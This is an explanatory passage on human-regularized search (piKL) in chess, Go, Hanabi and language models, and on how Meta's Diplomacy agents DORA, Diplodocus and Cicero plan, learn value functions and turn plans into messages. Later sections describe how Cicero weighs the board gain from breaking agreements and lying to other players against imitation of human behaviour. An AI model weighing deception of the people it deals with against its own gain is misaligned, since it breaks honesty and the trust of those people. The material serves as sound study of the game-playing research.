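where $N(a)$ is the number of times it has already tried move $a$, and $\tau$ comes from the imitation model. The second term draws the search toward moves that people like, especially if it has rarely tried them. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this rule approximately maximizes value with a KL penalty, although with the two policies in the divergence swapped. The constant $c$ does the work of lambda, and a higher $c$ keeps the search closer to the human model.

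With only 50 simulated continuations per move, the search raised the strongest Maia's accuracy in predicting the moves of players at its own level from 53.2% to 54.3%. With the same setting, the program won 88% of games against Maia without search. In Go, accuracy in predicting professionals' moves rose from 57.8% to 58.5%, with a similar win rate. With a weaker penalty for departing from human moves, the chess program won 94% of games but predicted human moves less accurately than Maia without search.

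The search helped most when players had the skill and time to look ahead, which supports the earlier suggestion that imitation falls short of strong chess players because those players calculate. The best improvement was 0.2 points for players rated around 1100. For players rated around 1900, it was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move. Diplomacy players think ahead too, but much of their thinking is about what six others intend, which a search over one turn may not capture.

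In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) had people play against a new chess program called Allie. Jacob and colleagues had not tested their earlier program against people. Allie was trained on 91 million Lichess games to predict a person's next move, the time the person would spend on it and the result of the game. It searches in proportion to the predicted thinking time, so it looks further ahead in positions where a person would think longer. Its imitation policy alone matched 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for whichever Maia model best fitted the players' ratings.

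The researchers collected 7,483 online chess games in which 2,412 people played against several versions of Allie or a Maia baseline. The aim was to match the opponent's level rather than to win. The version with adaptive search came within 49 Elo points of its opponents' level on average, for opponents rated from 1000 to 2600. A version without search did worse, and so did one that spread the same total amount of search evenly over all moves. The adaptive version was almost evenly matched with opponents rated 2500. So imitation with a little search can reach grandmaster strength in chess without any self-play, which imitation alone had not done.

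Allie searches with a policy and a value function that were both learned from human games. *Matilda* (2026) instead starts with a human model's ranking of moves and learns to reorder it using the results of a conventional chess engine's search. This could help predict the moves of strong players, whose choices depend on consequences that a human-trained value function may misjudge.

### Partners in Hanabi

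Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They can give each other only a limited number of hints, so success depends on reading a partner's hints as intended. Scores go up to 25, much larger than shares of a Diplomacy game, so the useful lambdas are also larger.

Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player games of Hanabi and added a search with a KL penalty. Pairs of imitation policies that always chose their most likely action averaged 19.7 points. When both players used search, they averaged 20.0 without a penalty and 23.7 with a penalty weight (lambda) of 0.5. The penalty helped far more than it had in Diplomacy, because each player's search modeled the partner as following the imitation policy, and without a penalty both players departed too far from that policy for the model to hold. Unpenalized search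 predicted 25% of human moves, compared with 64% for imitation. At a lambda of 10, search predicted human moves as well as imitation did and still averaged 22.0 points.

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hu, Wu and colleagues tested the idea with human partners. They used penalized search to generate games by simulated players of various skill levels, then trained an agent to cooperate with those players, penalizing it for departing from human play. The agent also ran a penalized search during the game itself. They compared it with an agent trained, without a penalty, to be the best partner for a plain imitation policy.

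Each of 56 volunteers played once with each agent and once with a human expert, without knowing which was which. The new agent averaged 17.2 points, the baseline 16.7 and the experts 14.5. The standard errors were about 1.3 points, so the difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance. Volunteers who were experts themselves did best with another expert, averaging 23.1 points, compared with 19.3 when they played with the new agent. Experts share conventions that are less common in the training data, which came from a more casual site.

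In a second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. Games with the new agent averaged 22.2 points and 32% had perfect scores, compared with 21.2 points and 23% for the baseline. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 10% of the time for the average and 6% for perfect games. These results are suggestive, but Hu and colleagues could not run enough games to test the three steps separately, so the experiment doesn't show which use of the penalty helped.

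### The same penalty in language models

A language model can give one answer when asked a question directly and a different one when asked whether each possible answer is correct. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, used piKL to reconcile the two. They set up a game between a generator and a discriminator. The generator is told to signal "correct" or "incorrect" by choosing an answer, and the discriminator sees only the answer and guesses the signal. Both score a point if the guess is right.

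Without a penalty, the two players in this game can again settle on an arbitrary convention. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, they can agree that "Nairobi" means correct and "Honolulu" means incorrect, and still score perfectly. The researchers therefore penalized both players for departing from the language model's original probabilities, which favor the usual meaning, and ran piKL for 5,000 rounds. The method does not retrain the model and can only choose among answers that the model has already proposed. On several benchmarks, it let a model with 7 billion parameters outperform models with 65 billion and 540 billion that used standard methods. Those models date from 2022 and 2023.

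The objective also resembles one common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers fine-tune a language model to earn a high reward, minus a KL penalty for departing from the original model. For a fixed reward, the ideal fine-tuned model again gives each response its original probability times $e^{\text{reward}/\lambda}$, rescaled. But fine-tuning changes the model's parameters once, for all later prompts, whereas piKL keeps its models fixed and solves a new problem on every turn. The usual reward in fine-tuning also depends only on the prompt and the response. In Diplomacy, the value of an action also depends on what six other players do, so piKL has to compute their policies along with its own.

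## Learning what positions are worth from simulated games

Cicero's planner simulates only one turn, then uses the value function to judge the resulting position. Errors in the value function therefore lead directly to bad moves, which may be why SearchBot favored sending a Turkish army to Armenia.

SearchBot and the first piKL programs learned their value functions from human games. Cicero's value function comes from self-play, which supplies far more games but tends to produce conventions that people don't share. Meta's team first worked on this problem in two no-press programs, DORA and Diplodocus, and then adapted the solution to the version of Diplomacy in which players talk.

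### Few results and a lot of noise

In the supplement to the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues write that the webDiplomacy records contain only about 100,000 final results for training a value function, and that a final result is an extremely noisy estimate of what an earlier position was worth. A player may have an excellent position in 1903 but finish with nothing because an ally attacked in 1906, and the training data then label the 1903 position as worthless.

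In a later tournament with human players, a program's average score over 50 games had a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which means a single game's score typically differs from the average by about 28 points (4 × √50). With that much noise, estimating a position's value with a standard error of one point would take about 800 games from that position, and after the opening turns hardly any position occurs twice. Each recorded game contributes many positions, but they all share one result. The model therefore has to pool results from positions that look similar, and learn which similarities matter from the same noisy results.

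The results of human games also reflect players' mistakes. A stalemate line is a row of units that even a much larger enemy can't break through if the defenders give the right orders every turn. Human players sometimes give the wrong ones, so their average result understates what the position is worth to a careful player.

Jacob and colleagues found that a value function learned from limited human data gave more accurate estimates when the imitation policy first played a few more turns from the position. Averaging over many of these continuations removes some of the noise. But the imitation policy blunders, so positions that require accurate play remain hard to judge.

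### What a simulator can and cannot supply

Diplomacy's rules leave nothing to chance. A program can calculate exactly what follows from any set of orders, and can play as many games as its computers allow. It also doesn't have to wait for final results. In the DORA paper, Bakhtin and colleagues updated the estimated value $V(s)$ of a position $s$ after looking one turn ahead. Leaving out a discount factor, the rule for a position in the middle of a game is

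$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V(s) + \alpha \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\, V(f(s,a))$$

Here $a$ is a combination of actions by all the players, $\sigma(a)$ is the probability the search assigns to it, and $f(s,a)$ is the position it leads to. The step size $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the current estimate for a player is 20%, but the possible next positions are worth 30% on average, weighted by the search's probabilities. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises to 21%. At the end of a game, the actual score replaces the estimate, and over many games these scores also affect the estimates for earlier positions. There are too many positions to list, so a neural network stores the estimates, and training adjusts its output toward the right-hand side of the rule.

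The simulator shows exactly which attacks succeed, and over many games the program learns which formations hold and which centers are hard to defend. But the rule also needs $\sigma$, the players' choices, which the simulator can't supply. This isn't a problem in a two-player zero-sum game, where each position has a single value under best play by both sides. With seven players, the value of a position depends on who will cooperate with whom. Self-play estimates what the position is worth among copies of the program, but it gives no evidence about whether a human neighbor would return a favor or give up a good position for revenge.

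### DORA

DORA learned no-press Diplomacy without any human games. On each turn of self-play, a policy network proposed up to 50 actions for each player, and regret matching computed each player's policy over those candidates. The outcome trained both the value function and the policy network.

A program that starts by choosing at random may never propose the few good actions in a position, and so never learn from them. DORA therefore also tries variations on the candidates it already has. It picks a place on the map, gives random new orders to the player's units around it, and repeats this until it has about 1,000 variations. If the best variation clearly improves the player's expected score, it becomes a candidate. Bakhtin and colleagues adapted this step from a method called double oracle, and DORA stands for "Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration". In the position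 where only two of Austria's more than four million legal actions would dislodge a French unit, DORA's trained policy network proposed one of the two unaided.

Five strong players, including the top-ranked player of the variant on webDiplomacy, played DORA in a two-player variant, France against Austria. DORA scored 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own random choices, and none of the five had a winning record against it. But a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of its games against it.

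The seven-player results were very different. In each row of the table, one program plays against six copies of another, so an equal share would be 14.3%.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

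An outsider playing against six copies of DORA scored almost nothing, yet a single DORA did worse than average against six SearchBots. In the last two rows, each version of DORA did badly among copies of the other, so a difference in strength can't explain the results. Different conventions could, because two allies have to agree on which unit attacks and which one supports it, and separate training runs can settle on different answers.

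### Drift from a human starting point

Starting self-play from human habits might avoid this. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues tried that in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020). Their policy and value networks began by imitating people. In each round, the method searched for actions that would defeat an earlier policy, then trained the networks on those actions and the results of the games. One version took more of the earlier policies into account to try to limit drift from human conventions. It beat plain imitation, but programs that searched during play were stronger.

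Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a version of DORA that started from human games. After 100,000 training updates, one copy scored 20.5% against six SearchBots, almost twice DORA's score. After 300,000 updates it scored 18.6%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

A further version kept using the original imitation policy to propose actions during the training games, which restricted the search to moves that people plausibly make. The results were much better, but the drift was also easier to see. The score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000, and scores against DipNet fell too. The program was presumably still improving against copies of itself, but more training made it worse against human-like opponents.

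Imitation sets only the starting point of training. Each later change improves the program's play against current copies of itself, which then change too, and nothing keeps its play close to that of humans. Restricting the candidates slows the drift, but as with SearchBot, the program can still come to prefer the rarer ones.

### Self-play with a penalty

For Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the regret matching in DORA's training with DiL-piKL, the planner that draws each simulated player's anchor strength from a distribution. The networks again started from human games, but the search on every turn of every game penalized departures from a human anchor policy, which stayed fixed throughout training. Because the human policy supplied sensible moves, the program no longer needed DORA's method of finding new ones.

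Diplodocus-High trained with lambdas of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1, so both versions mixed simulated players who mostly played as humans usually do with others who gave more weight to the score. The value function therefore learned what positions are worth when everyone continues to play well but in a human way. Its estimates also reflected play with fewer blunders than the imitation policy makes, which helps with stalemate lines.

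The researchers tracked the programs during training, using about 630 human games that the imitation policy had not seen. DORA and the unpenalized program with a human start moved away from human play as training went on. Diplodocus-High scored much better against human-like opponents and remained good at predicting human moves.

They also trained a simpler rival, BRBot, in games where one player maximized its score and the other six followed the imitation policy. BRBot is thus an approximate best response to that policy. This approach uses human data but relies on the assumption that people never think ahead.

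In games among programs drawn at random from a pool, Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%. The version of DORA with fixed human proposals averaged 20%, BRBot 18% and DORA itself 13%, all with standard errors of about one point. The pool may have favored Diplodocus somewhat, since five of its eight regular members also planned with DiL-piKL.

### The Diplodocus tournament

The team then tested four programs against people in 200 no-press games, 50 for each program. Each game had one program and six humans. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that one player in every game was a program, but not which one. They had five minutes per turn, and the organizers paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude. Games ended at a random point, usually between the game years 1909 and 1913, to keep players from planning around a known last turn.

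| Program | Average score | Standard error | Elo rank among 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The human with the highest Elo rating averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of 6 points. Two people had higher averages than either version of Diplodocus, but one of them played only two games and the other only one. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or to separate it clearly from BRBot on these results alone. They conclude that Diplodocus plays at least at the level of the experts in this group. The contractor running the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules specified.

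Diplodocus-High scored 14 points more than DORA, a difference nearly three times its standard error. DORA's six opponents must have averaged about 14.5%, so a program that had beaten top players in the two-player game was about as good as an ordinary participant in this one. The tournament is therefore good evidence that human data matter, but weak evidence that penalized self-play is better than exploiting a clone, because Diplodocus-High led BRBot by only 4 points, with a standard error of almost 6. The larger gap in the games among programs is better evidence for penalized self-play, although no people played in those games.

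Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but two preferred Diplodocus-Low, which the third called "very weak". They were more consistent about DORA. One thought it misjudged what people were likely to do, and another saw it attack too many players at once. BRBot kept offering help to everybody, which one expert said amounts to signaling nothing. This may work better on clones than on people. The same expert found Diplodocus-High tactically excellent but uncooperative, and predicted that this style "will not hold up in press games".

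### Accounting for conversations that nobody simulates

Players who can talk coordinate better, which changes what positions are worth. A lone army facing two neighbors is in more danger if the neighbors can agree on a joint attack. A value function for full-press Diplomacy has to account for this, but generating millions of conversations during self-play would have taken an enormous amount of computation.

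In the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues avoided this by using the traces that conversations leave in people's orders. If England and France have agreed on an attack, the records show a French move and a matching English support, even without the messages. The team therefore trained an imitation policy to predict the actions of all seven players jointly, from the board and recent orders. This joint policy became the anchor for self-play, under a variant of the planner called Correlated and Shared (CoShar) piKL. In each round, the planner gives a combination of actions $a = (a_1, \dots, a_7)$ a probability of

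$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{7} \frac{Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\right\}$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the joint anchor's probability for the whole combination and $Q_i(a_i)$ is player $i$'s expected score from their own part of it. If the players' actions in the anchor are independent of one another, this is the same as ordinary piKL.

Suppose a French army in Ruhr can attack either Belgium or Holland, and an English fleet in the North Sea can support either attack. In the invented numbers below, people choose each target half the time, and the English support matches the French attack in 90% of cases because the players have talked. Holland is worth 3 percentage points more to France, England values both equally, and lambda is 0.03.

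| France attacks | England supports an attack on | Joint anchor | After planning with the joint anchor | After planning with separate anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Belgium | 45% | 24% | 13% |
| Holland | Holland | 45% | 66% | 37% |
| Belgium | Holland | 5% | 3% | 13% |
| Holland | Belgium | 5% | 7% | 37% |

With the joint anchor, both players shift toward Holland and the orders still match 90% of the time. With a separate anchor for each player, France shifts toward Holland but England doesn't, and the orders match only half the time. A value function trained on games with separate anchors would underestimate how dangerous England and France are together.

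CoShar piKL is too slow to run in full. According to the supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues, seven players with 35 candidate actions each have more than 10<sup>10</sup> combinations, or about 64 billion. Cicero's training used a cheaper method called correlated best response. For each player's candidate action, it estimates the expected score by drawing the other players' actions from the current policy network, on the assumption that the player chooses that candidate. It then draws combinations as if everyone acted independently, and corrects for this by weighting each combination by

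$$w(a) = \frac{\tau(a)}{\prod_i \tau(a_i)}$$

In the example, a matching attack and support get a weight of 0.45/0.25, or 1.8, and a mismatched pair gets 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. Drawing again in proportion to these weights restores most of the coordination in the human data. Training then moves the policy network a small step toward the result. Full CoShar piKL would repeat the calculation for many rounds on every turn, but this method does it once per turn and relies on long training for the repetition.

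The resulting value function reflects the usual effects of conversation, but not the effects of a particular conversation, because it doesn't receive the messages. If two games have the same units, centers and recent orders, it assigns the same values in both, even if the players have lied to each other in only one of them.

### Testing the value functions

Running many tests with people was impractical, so Bakhtin and colleagues used simulated opponents. They measured the effect of coordination by letting one policy control six players against a single program that used search. The six players scored a total of 47% when separate imitation policies chose their moves and 52% when the joint imitation policy did. A player acting alone scored 13% with either policy, so the five-point difference came from coordination. Cicero's self-play policy raised the six players' total to 54%, and a single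 player using it scored 20% against six coordinating players.

The team then compared four value functions in two tests. In the first, the agent faced six imitation players that coordinated through the joint policy. In the second, it played in a pool of search programs that chose their moves independently.

| Source of the value function | Against six coordinating players | Among independent searchers |
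|---|---|---|
| Continuations played by separate imitation policies | 45% | 17% |
| Continuations played by the joint imitation policy | 46% | 15% |
| Self-play with separate anchors, as in Diplodocus | 47% | 26% |
| Self-play with the joint anchor, as in Cicero | 55% | 22% |

The standard errors are about one point. Cicero's value function was clearly the best against coordinating players, where the Diplodocus method hardly improved on imitation. Among players who did not coordinate, the Diplodocus method was better by four points. Both used simulated games with exact rules and a penalty for departing from human play, so the reversal probably comes from the training methods' different assumptions about other players. A value function trained on the assumption that neighbors act together overestimates some threats and opportunities when they don't.

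Full-press Diplomacy among people should resemble the first test more than the second, so the results support the team's choice for Cicero. But the first test also suited Cicero's method, because the opponents coordinated through the same kind of joint imitation policy that served as the anchor in training. Real players may coordinate less reliably, or in response to things said earlier in the game that neither the joint policy nor the value function could account for.

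## How Cicero chooses its moves during a conversation

Cicero's value function doesn't take messages as input, so conversation can affect the plan only through the anchor policy. In no-press programs, the anchor comes from a model whose only inputs are the board and past orders. Cicero's anchor model also takes the messages as input, so the anchor can change after each message even if the position stays the same.

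### From conversation to candidate actions

Brown and colleagues built the anchor model by taking a language model they had already trained on Diplomacy conversations and training it to predict orders. It predicts the orders of all seven players, but always from one player's point of view. When Cicero plays England, the model can use Austria's messages to England to forecast Austria's orders, but not Austria's messages to Italy, because England never sees those.

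The planner then makes a shortlist of actions for each player, starting with 30 sampled from the anchor policy. Sampling more would be slow, because a large model has to generate each action, and could still miss good moves that people seldom make. The planner therefore also samples up to 1,024 actions from the policy that Cicero learned in self-play, which takes much less computation to run but does not take messages into account. It keeps the 30 that are most probable under this policy, and the anchor model calculates the probability of each given the conversation. Of the resulting 60 actions, the planner keeps the 35 with the highest anchor probability.

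An unusual but strong move can therefore reach the shortlist through self-play, although it drops out if the anchor model assigns it too low a probability. An action that makes sense only because of an odd agreement probably has to come from the first 30.

### A separate search for each conversation

Diplodocus ran DiL-piKL, the planner that draws each simulated player's anchor strength from a distribution, for all seven players together. That works when everyone has the same information, but with private conversations it would let simulated players use information the real players don't have. Suppose Cicero plays Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria. The discussion makes that move more likely under the anchor. If France were part of the same search, the simulated France would adapt to the move over many rounds, although the real France has heard nothing about it.

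Cicero instead runs six searches, one with each other player. When Cicero plays Italy, its search with Austria takes the anchors for both countries from the conversation between them. Cicero's own anchor then represents what Austria has reason to expect of it. *CICERO* (2022), Meta AI's announcement of the system, explains that the program "also predicts what other players think the agent's policy will be".

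Each search runs for 256 rounds. In every round, Cicero and the other player each draw an anchor strength and then an action. The self-play policy chooses actions for the remaining five players based on the pair's choices. A simulator carries out the orders, and the value function estimates the new position's value to each of the pair. At the end, the planner has a forecast of what the other player will do.

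The five other actions come from a single joint draw, so they can reflect deals that Cicero can't observe, such as a French attack that Germany supports. But the self-play policy ignores messages, so what Germany has told Cicero affects only the search with Germany, not the one with Austria.

The searches use six anchor strengths between 0.001 and 0.3, each about three times the one before, with equal probability. Brown and colleagues also scaled these values to the position:

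$$\lambda' = \lambda \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s) + 0.01^2}}{0.05}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ measures how much the player's estimated score varies over 100 simulated continuations up to the next round of talks. A standard deviation of five percentage points, typical at the start of a game, leaves lambda almost unchanged, and ten points doubles it. The team had noticed informally that people seem to react less to a given difference in value when uncertainty is high. On the first turn, the team multiplied every lambda by a further ten so that Cicero's openings and its forecasts would be as varied as human openings.

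### Restoring coordination among the other players

The six searches produce six separate forecasts, which can't be combined as if the players acted independently. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Germany privately agrees to support a French move to either Ruhr or Munich. Cicero can't determine which, but the French move and the German support will probably match.

To restore such links, the planner draws 1,000 combinations of the other six players' actions from the separate forecasts. It then weights them as in Cicero's training, but takes the ratio of joint to separate probabilities from the self-play policy instead of the human anchor.

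Suppose the two searches predict that France will choose Ruhr with a probability of 80% and that Germany will support a move there with a probability of 70%. Suppose also that the self-play policy considers both targets equally likely and has the two players match 90% of the time. The weights then change the forecast as follows:

| France moves to | Germany supports a move to | Separate forecasts | Weight | After reweighting |
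|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 56% | 1.8 | 85% |
| Ruhr | Munich | 24% | 0.2 | 4% |
| Munich | Ruhr | 14% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Munich | Munich | 6% | 1.8 | 9% |

The orders now match 94% of the time instead of 62%, and Ruhr is still the more likely target, as the conversations suggested. However, the weights reflect only how players usually coordinate in such a position. If France and Germany have quarreled in private, Cicero will still predict that they will cooperate unless their orders or their messages to Cicero suggest otherwise.

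### Cicero's own action

Cicero now has a joint forecast for the other six players, $\pi_{-i}$, and chooses the action

$$a_i^* = \arg\max_{a_i} \left[ u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \ln \tau_i(a_i) \right], \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

where $u_i$ is Cicero's expected score on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\tau_i$ is its anchor policy. The result is the most likely action under the piKL policy for a lambda of 0.003. Cicero doesn't draw at random from that policy, because committing to one action helps keep its messages consistent with its moves.

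If one action has an anchor probability of 50% and another has 1%, the anchor term favors the first by 0.003 × ln(50), or about 0.012. The rarer action therefore ranks higher if it raises the expected score by more than about 1.2 percentage points. That threshold is 0.2 points if people choose one action twice as often as the other, and 2.1 points if they choose it a thousand times as often. These amounts are small compared with an average player's score, although many good moves differ by less.

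As in Diplodocus, the anchor is weaker when Cicero finally chooses its move than in most of the forecasts, so the conversation affects what Cicero expects others to do more than what it does itself.

Planning also limits the damage from the false thanks for a convoy to Belgium, which raised the anchor probability of that move to 85%. If the convoy to Norway still had a probability of 10%, Cicero would choose it as long as it was worth at least 0.6 points more than the convoy to Belgium. Under Brown and colleagues' formula, a false claim can still change the choice between moves of nearly equal value, so a little of the weakness remains, although they write that planning eliminates it.

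When moves have exactly equal expected scores, the choice depends only on the anchor. The team gave an example on Reddit in December 2022, answering questions as MetaAI_Official. In a game that Cicero is certain to lose, it plays as a person would, which may mean retaliating against whoever attacked it. This retaliation comes from imitation, not the score, though an opponent might take it for a grudge.

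### Three replies to one proposal

Brown and colleagues illustrate the effect of conversation with a position in which Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. Both would gain by disengaging, and Cicero proposes this so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers then gave Cicero three different replies.

In one version England agrees and offers to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero now forecasts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. Cicero moves its fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

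If England instead replies that it can't trust France after fighting it all game, Cicero puts the probability of an English attack at about 90%. It keeps its armies on the coast to defend and sends the fleet to attack Edinburgh.

In the remaining reply, England sets a trap by again promising to leave the Channel, but only if France moves its armies from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium. The search finds that these moves would leave France too vulnerable, so Cicero keeps the armies where they are. It still cooperates by withdrawing the fleet to the North Atlantic, because that part of the plan remains good for France even though England may be lying.

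### Discounting promises without a lie detector

Cicero predicts what the other player will do without estimating whether their messages are true. Its anchor model learned from the orders people gave after similar messages, so its predictions should already allow for an ordinary amount of lying. The search then checks whether the player would gain by doing something else.

Suppose England promises to leave the Channel, and the anchor model gives an 80% chance that it will leave and a 20% chance that it will attack. If attacking is worth five percentage points more to England than leaving, the search raises the forecast of an attack to about 68%, averaged over the six anchor strengths. If attacking is worth five points less, the forecast falls to about 6%, even if the promise is worded identically.

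Cicero then chooses its move based on the forecast. Suppose that moving its armies away is worth 24% of the final score to Cicero if England leaves and 12% if England attacks, while keeping them on the coast is worth 20% either way. When an attack would benefit England, moving the armies is worth 15.8% on average, so Cicero keeps them on the coast. When an attack wouldn't benefit England, moving them is worth 23.3% on average, so Cicero moves them.

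In principle, this method is better suited to choosing moves than a test of sincerity would be, because a player may mean a promise when making it and then notice how much they could gain by breaking it. But the method depends on the value function. If the function's estimate of what England stands to gain is wrong, Cicero will rely on promises England is going to break or discount ones it is going to keep.

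Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, later used Cicero's value function to build an explicit detector. They calculate three quantities for each proposal:

- The "bait" is what the recipient would gain by following the proposal if the proposer keeps their side of it.
- The "switch" is what a recipient who follows the proposal would lose if the proposer then does something else.
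- The "edge" is what the proposer gains if the recipient complies while the proposer carries out a different plan.

A classifier combines these numbers with the text of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from human games, in which the senders had marked 80 as lies. It was right about 95% of the messages it flagged, whereas a general language model with 8 billion parameters flagged almost half of all messages when the researchers asked it directly. The 95% figure doesn't measure how many lies the classifier missed, so it doesn't show that most lies are detectable this way, but it does suggest that the value function helps identify offers that are too good to be true. Cicero's search uses much the same information, since England's edge makes an attack more likely in the forecast and the switch lowers the value of complying.

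### How much talking changes the plan

To measure how much messages help Cicero coordinate, Brown and colleagues compared the orders it gave in its games against people with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. They counted how often Cicero and another player coordinated, meaning that one supported the other's move and the supported unit actually made that move. This happened 2.6 times per game with Cicero's final orders and 2.1 times with the earlier ones, so a turn's conversation improved its coordination by about a quarter. The figure was 1.6 for orders from Diplodocus-High, which ignores all messages. The human players in the same games still coordinated more often than Cicero, at 3.5 times per game.

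*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often players could talk Cicero into a particular move. The researchers recorded everyone's plans before the talks in 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient's final orders included the suggested move but the original plan did not. People succeeded in 8.6% of their attempts with Cicero and 21.1% with other people.

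The software the researchers used to find suggestions in the messages missed some and misread others. The lower rate also doesn't show that Cicero was wrong to refuse, because a player who has already found the best move has less reason to change it, and some of the suggestions were presumably bad for Cicero. But together with the figures on support, the rate suggests that conversation influences Cicero's moves less than it influences a person's.

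### What the planner leaves out

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasons about dialogue only in terms of the players' actions on the current turn. Suppose Turkey offers to help Cicero next year in return for support now. Given this offer, the anchor model may predict that a person would accept. But neither the one-turn search nor the value function assigns any value to the favor Turkey would owe.

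The search also leaves out the value of trust. If breaking an agreement gains half a point on the board, the search counts the half point but not the loss of a willing ally. The anchor term can partly make up for this, because people usually keep agreements. If the anchor assigns a 90% probability to keeping the agreement and 5% to breaking it, Cicero needs a gain of about 0.9 points before it breaks it. That threshold depends on how common the betrayal would be among human players, not directly on how much the ally will matter later. Adam Lerer, one of Cicero's developers, wrote in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* that Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying".

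No step in Cicero's planner deduces that it will need a particular player's support later in the game, or crafts a strategy to win that player's favor, although Meta AI's announcement says Cicero can do both. Cicero can still behave as if it were courting an ally, because its anchor and message models imitate people who court allies, and because its value function learned from games in which neighbors often cooperate.

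Past dealings affect the plan mainly through the anchor model, which takes recent orders and earlier messages as input. This input is limited to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Cicero exchanged an average of 292 messages per game, so the oldest messages are likely to be left out.

Cicero had little time to recompute its plan at every message sent or received in the online league, where players had five minutes to talk each turn and Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message. The team gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used another to keep the orders up to date. To save time, Cicero kept its existing shortlists after its first message of the turn. It added ten newly drawn actions for itself and for each player who had written since, then recalculated all the anchor probabilities.

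Messages arrived so fast that restarting the computation after every one could have kept Cicero from ever replying. The machine handling each conversation therefore restarted only when the other player in that conversation wrote. As a result, a message to France could be based on a plan that didn't yet account for what Germany had written a few seconds earlier.

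## How Cicero turns a plan into messages

Cicero's language model was trained on human messages, so on its own it would propose the moves people usually propose. The developers wanted its messages to sound human but be about the planner's moves.

### Human wording for planned moves

Brown and colleagues started with R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that had learned English by restoring damaged passages of text from the internet. They fine-tuned it on the webDiplomacy messages, apart from 20,563 that they kept for validation. It takes much the same input as Cicero's model of human moves, but is trained to predict the message the sender wrote.

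Such a model estimates the probability $p(y \mid x)$ that a person in situation $x$ would write message $y$. This depends both on what people plan and on how they express it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $z$ is the intent, a set of planned moves. $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that a person in situation $x$ has those moves in mind, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that they would then write message $y$. Plain imitation copies both from people, while Cicero copies only the wording and gets $z$ from the planner. If nine players in ten would overlook a strong joint attack, a plain imitation model would rarely suggest it, but Cicero can suggest it whenever the planner finds it.

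On Reddit in December 2022, ClayStep noted that the language model could suggest good moves to people and asked whether it could also choose Cicero's own moves. The developers, posting as MetaAI_Official, replied that the suggestions were good because the planner had already found them. In another reply, they called the planner's control over the language model critical, because the language model then had much less need to learn strategy or even which moves are legal.

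In an example from Brown and colleagues, Cicero played England in a single position with several different intents. When the intent was to carry an army to Belgium with French help, Cicero wrote to France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" When the intent was to help France into Belgium instead, Cicero offered France its support. A third intent combined a landing in Norway with an aggressive move into the Barents Sea, next to Russia. Cicero told Germany about both moves but asked Russia only about Norway.

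The first message of a game was harder to control because there was no conversation to continue and the human examples varied widely in style and quality. The team therefore had Diplomacy experts write good opening messages. Before Cicero wrote its first message, the program inserted two of these into its history, as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, evaluators preferred the version with this prompting 73% of the time. So some of Cicero's early friendliness imitates a few experts rather than the average webDiplomacy player.

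### Attaching intents to old messages

The language model needs examples of messages paired with their intents to learn how wording depends on intent, but the records contain only messages and orders. Brown and colleagues define a message's intent as the actions its sender and recipient would most likely take, on this turn and the next few, if neither sent another message.

The orders that the two players eventually gave are a poor substitute for the plan a message describes, because the sender may have been lying or later messages may have changed the plan. Suppose England offers to help defend Belgium by asking France, "Do you want NTH to support BEL?" France answers that its army is leaving Belgium for Holland, England agrees to support that move, and their final orders are to attack Holland. If the training data paired England's first message with those orders, the language model would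 learn to talk about defending Belgium when the plan is to attack Holland.

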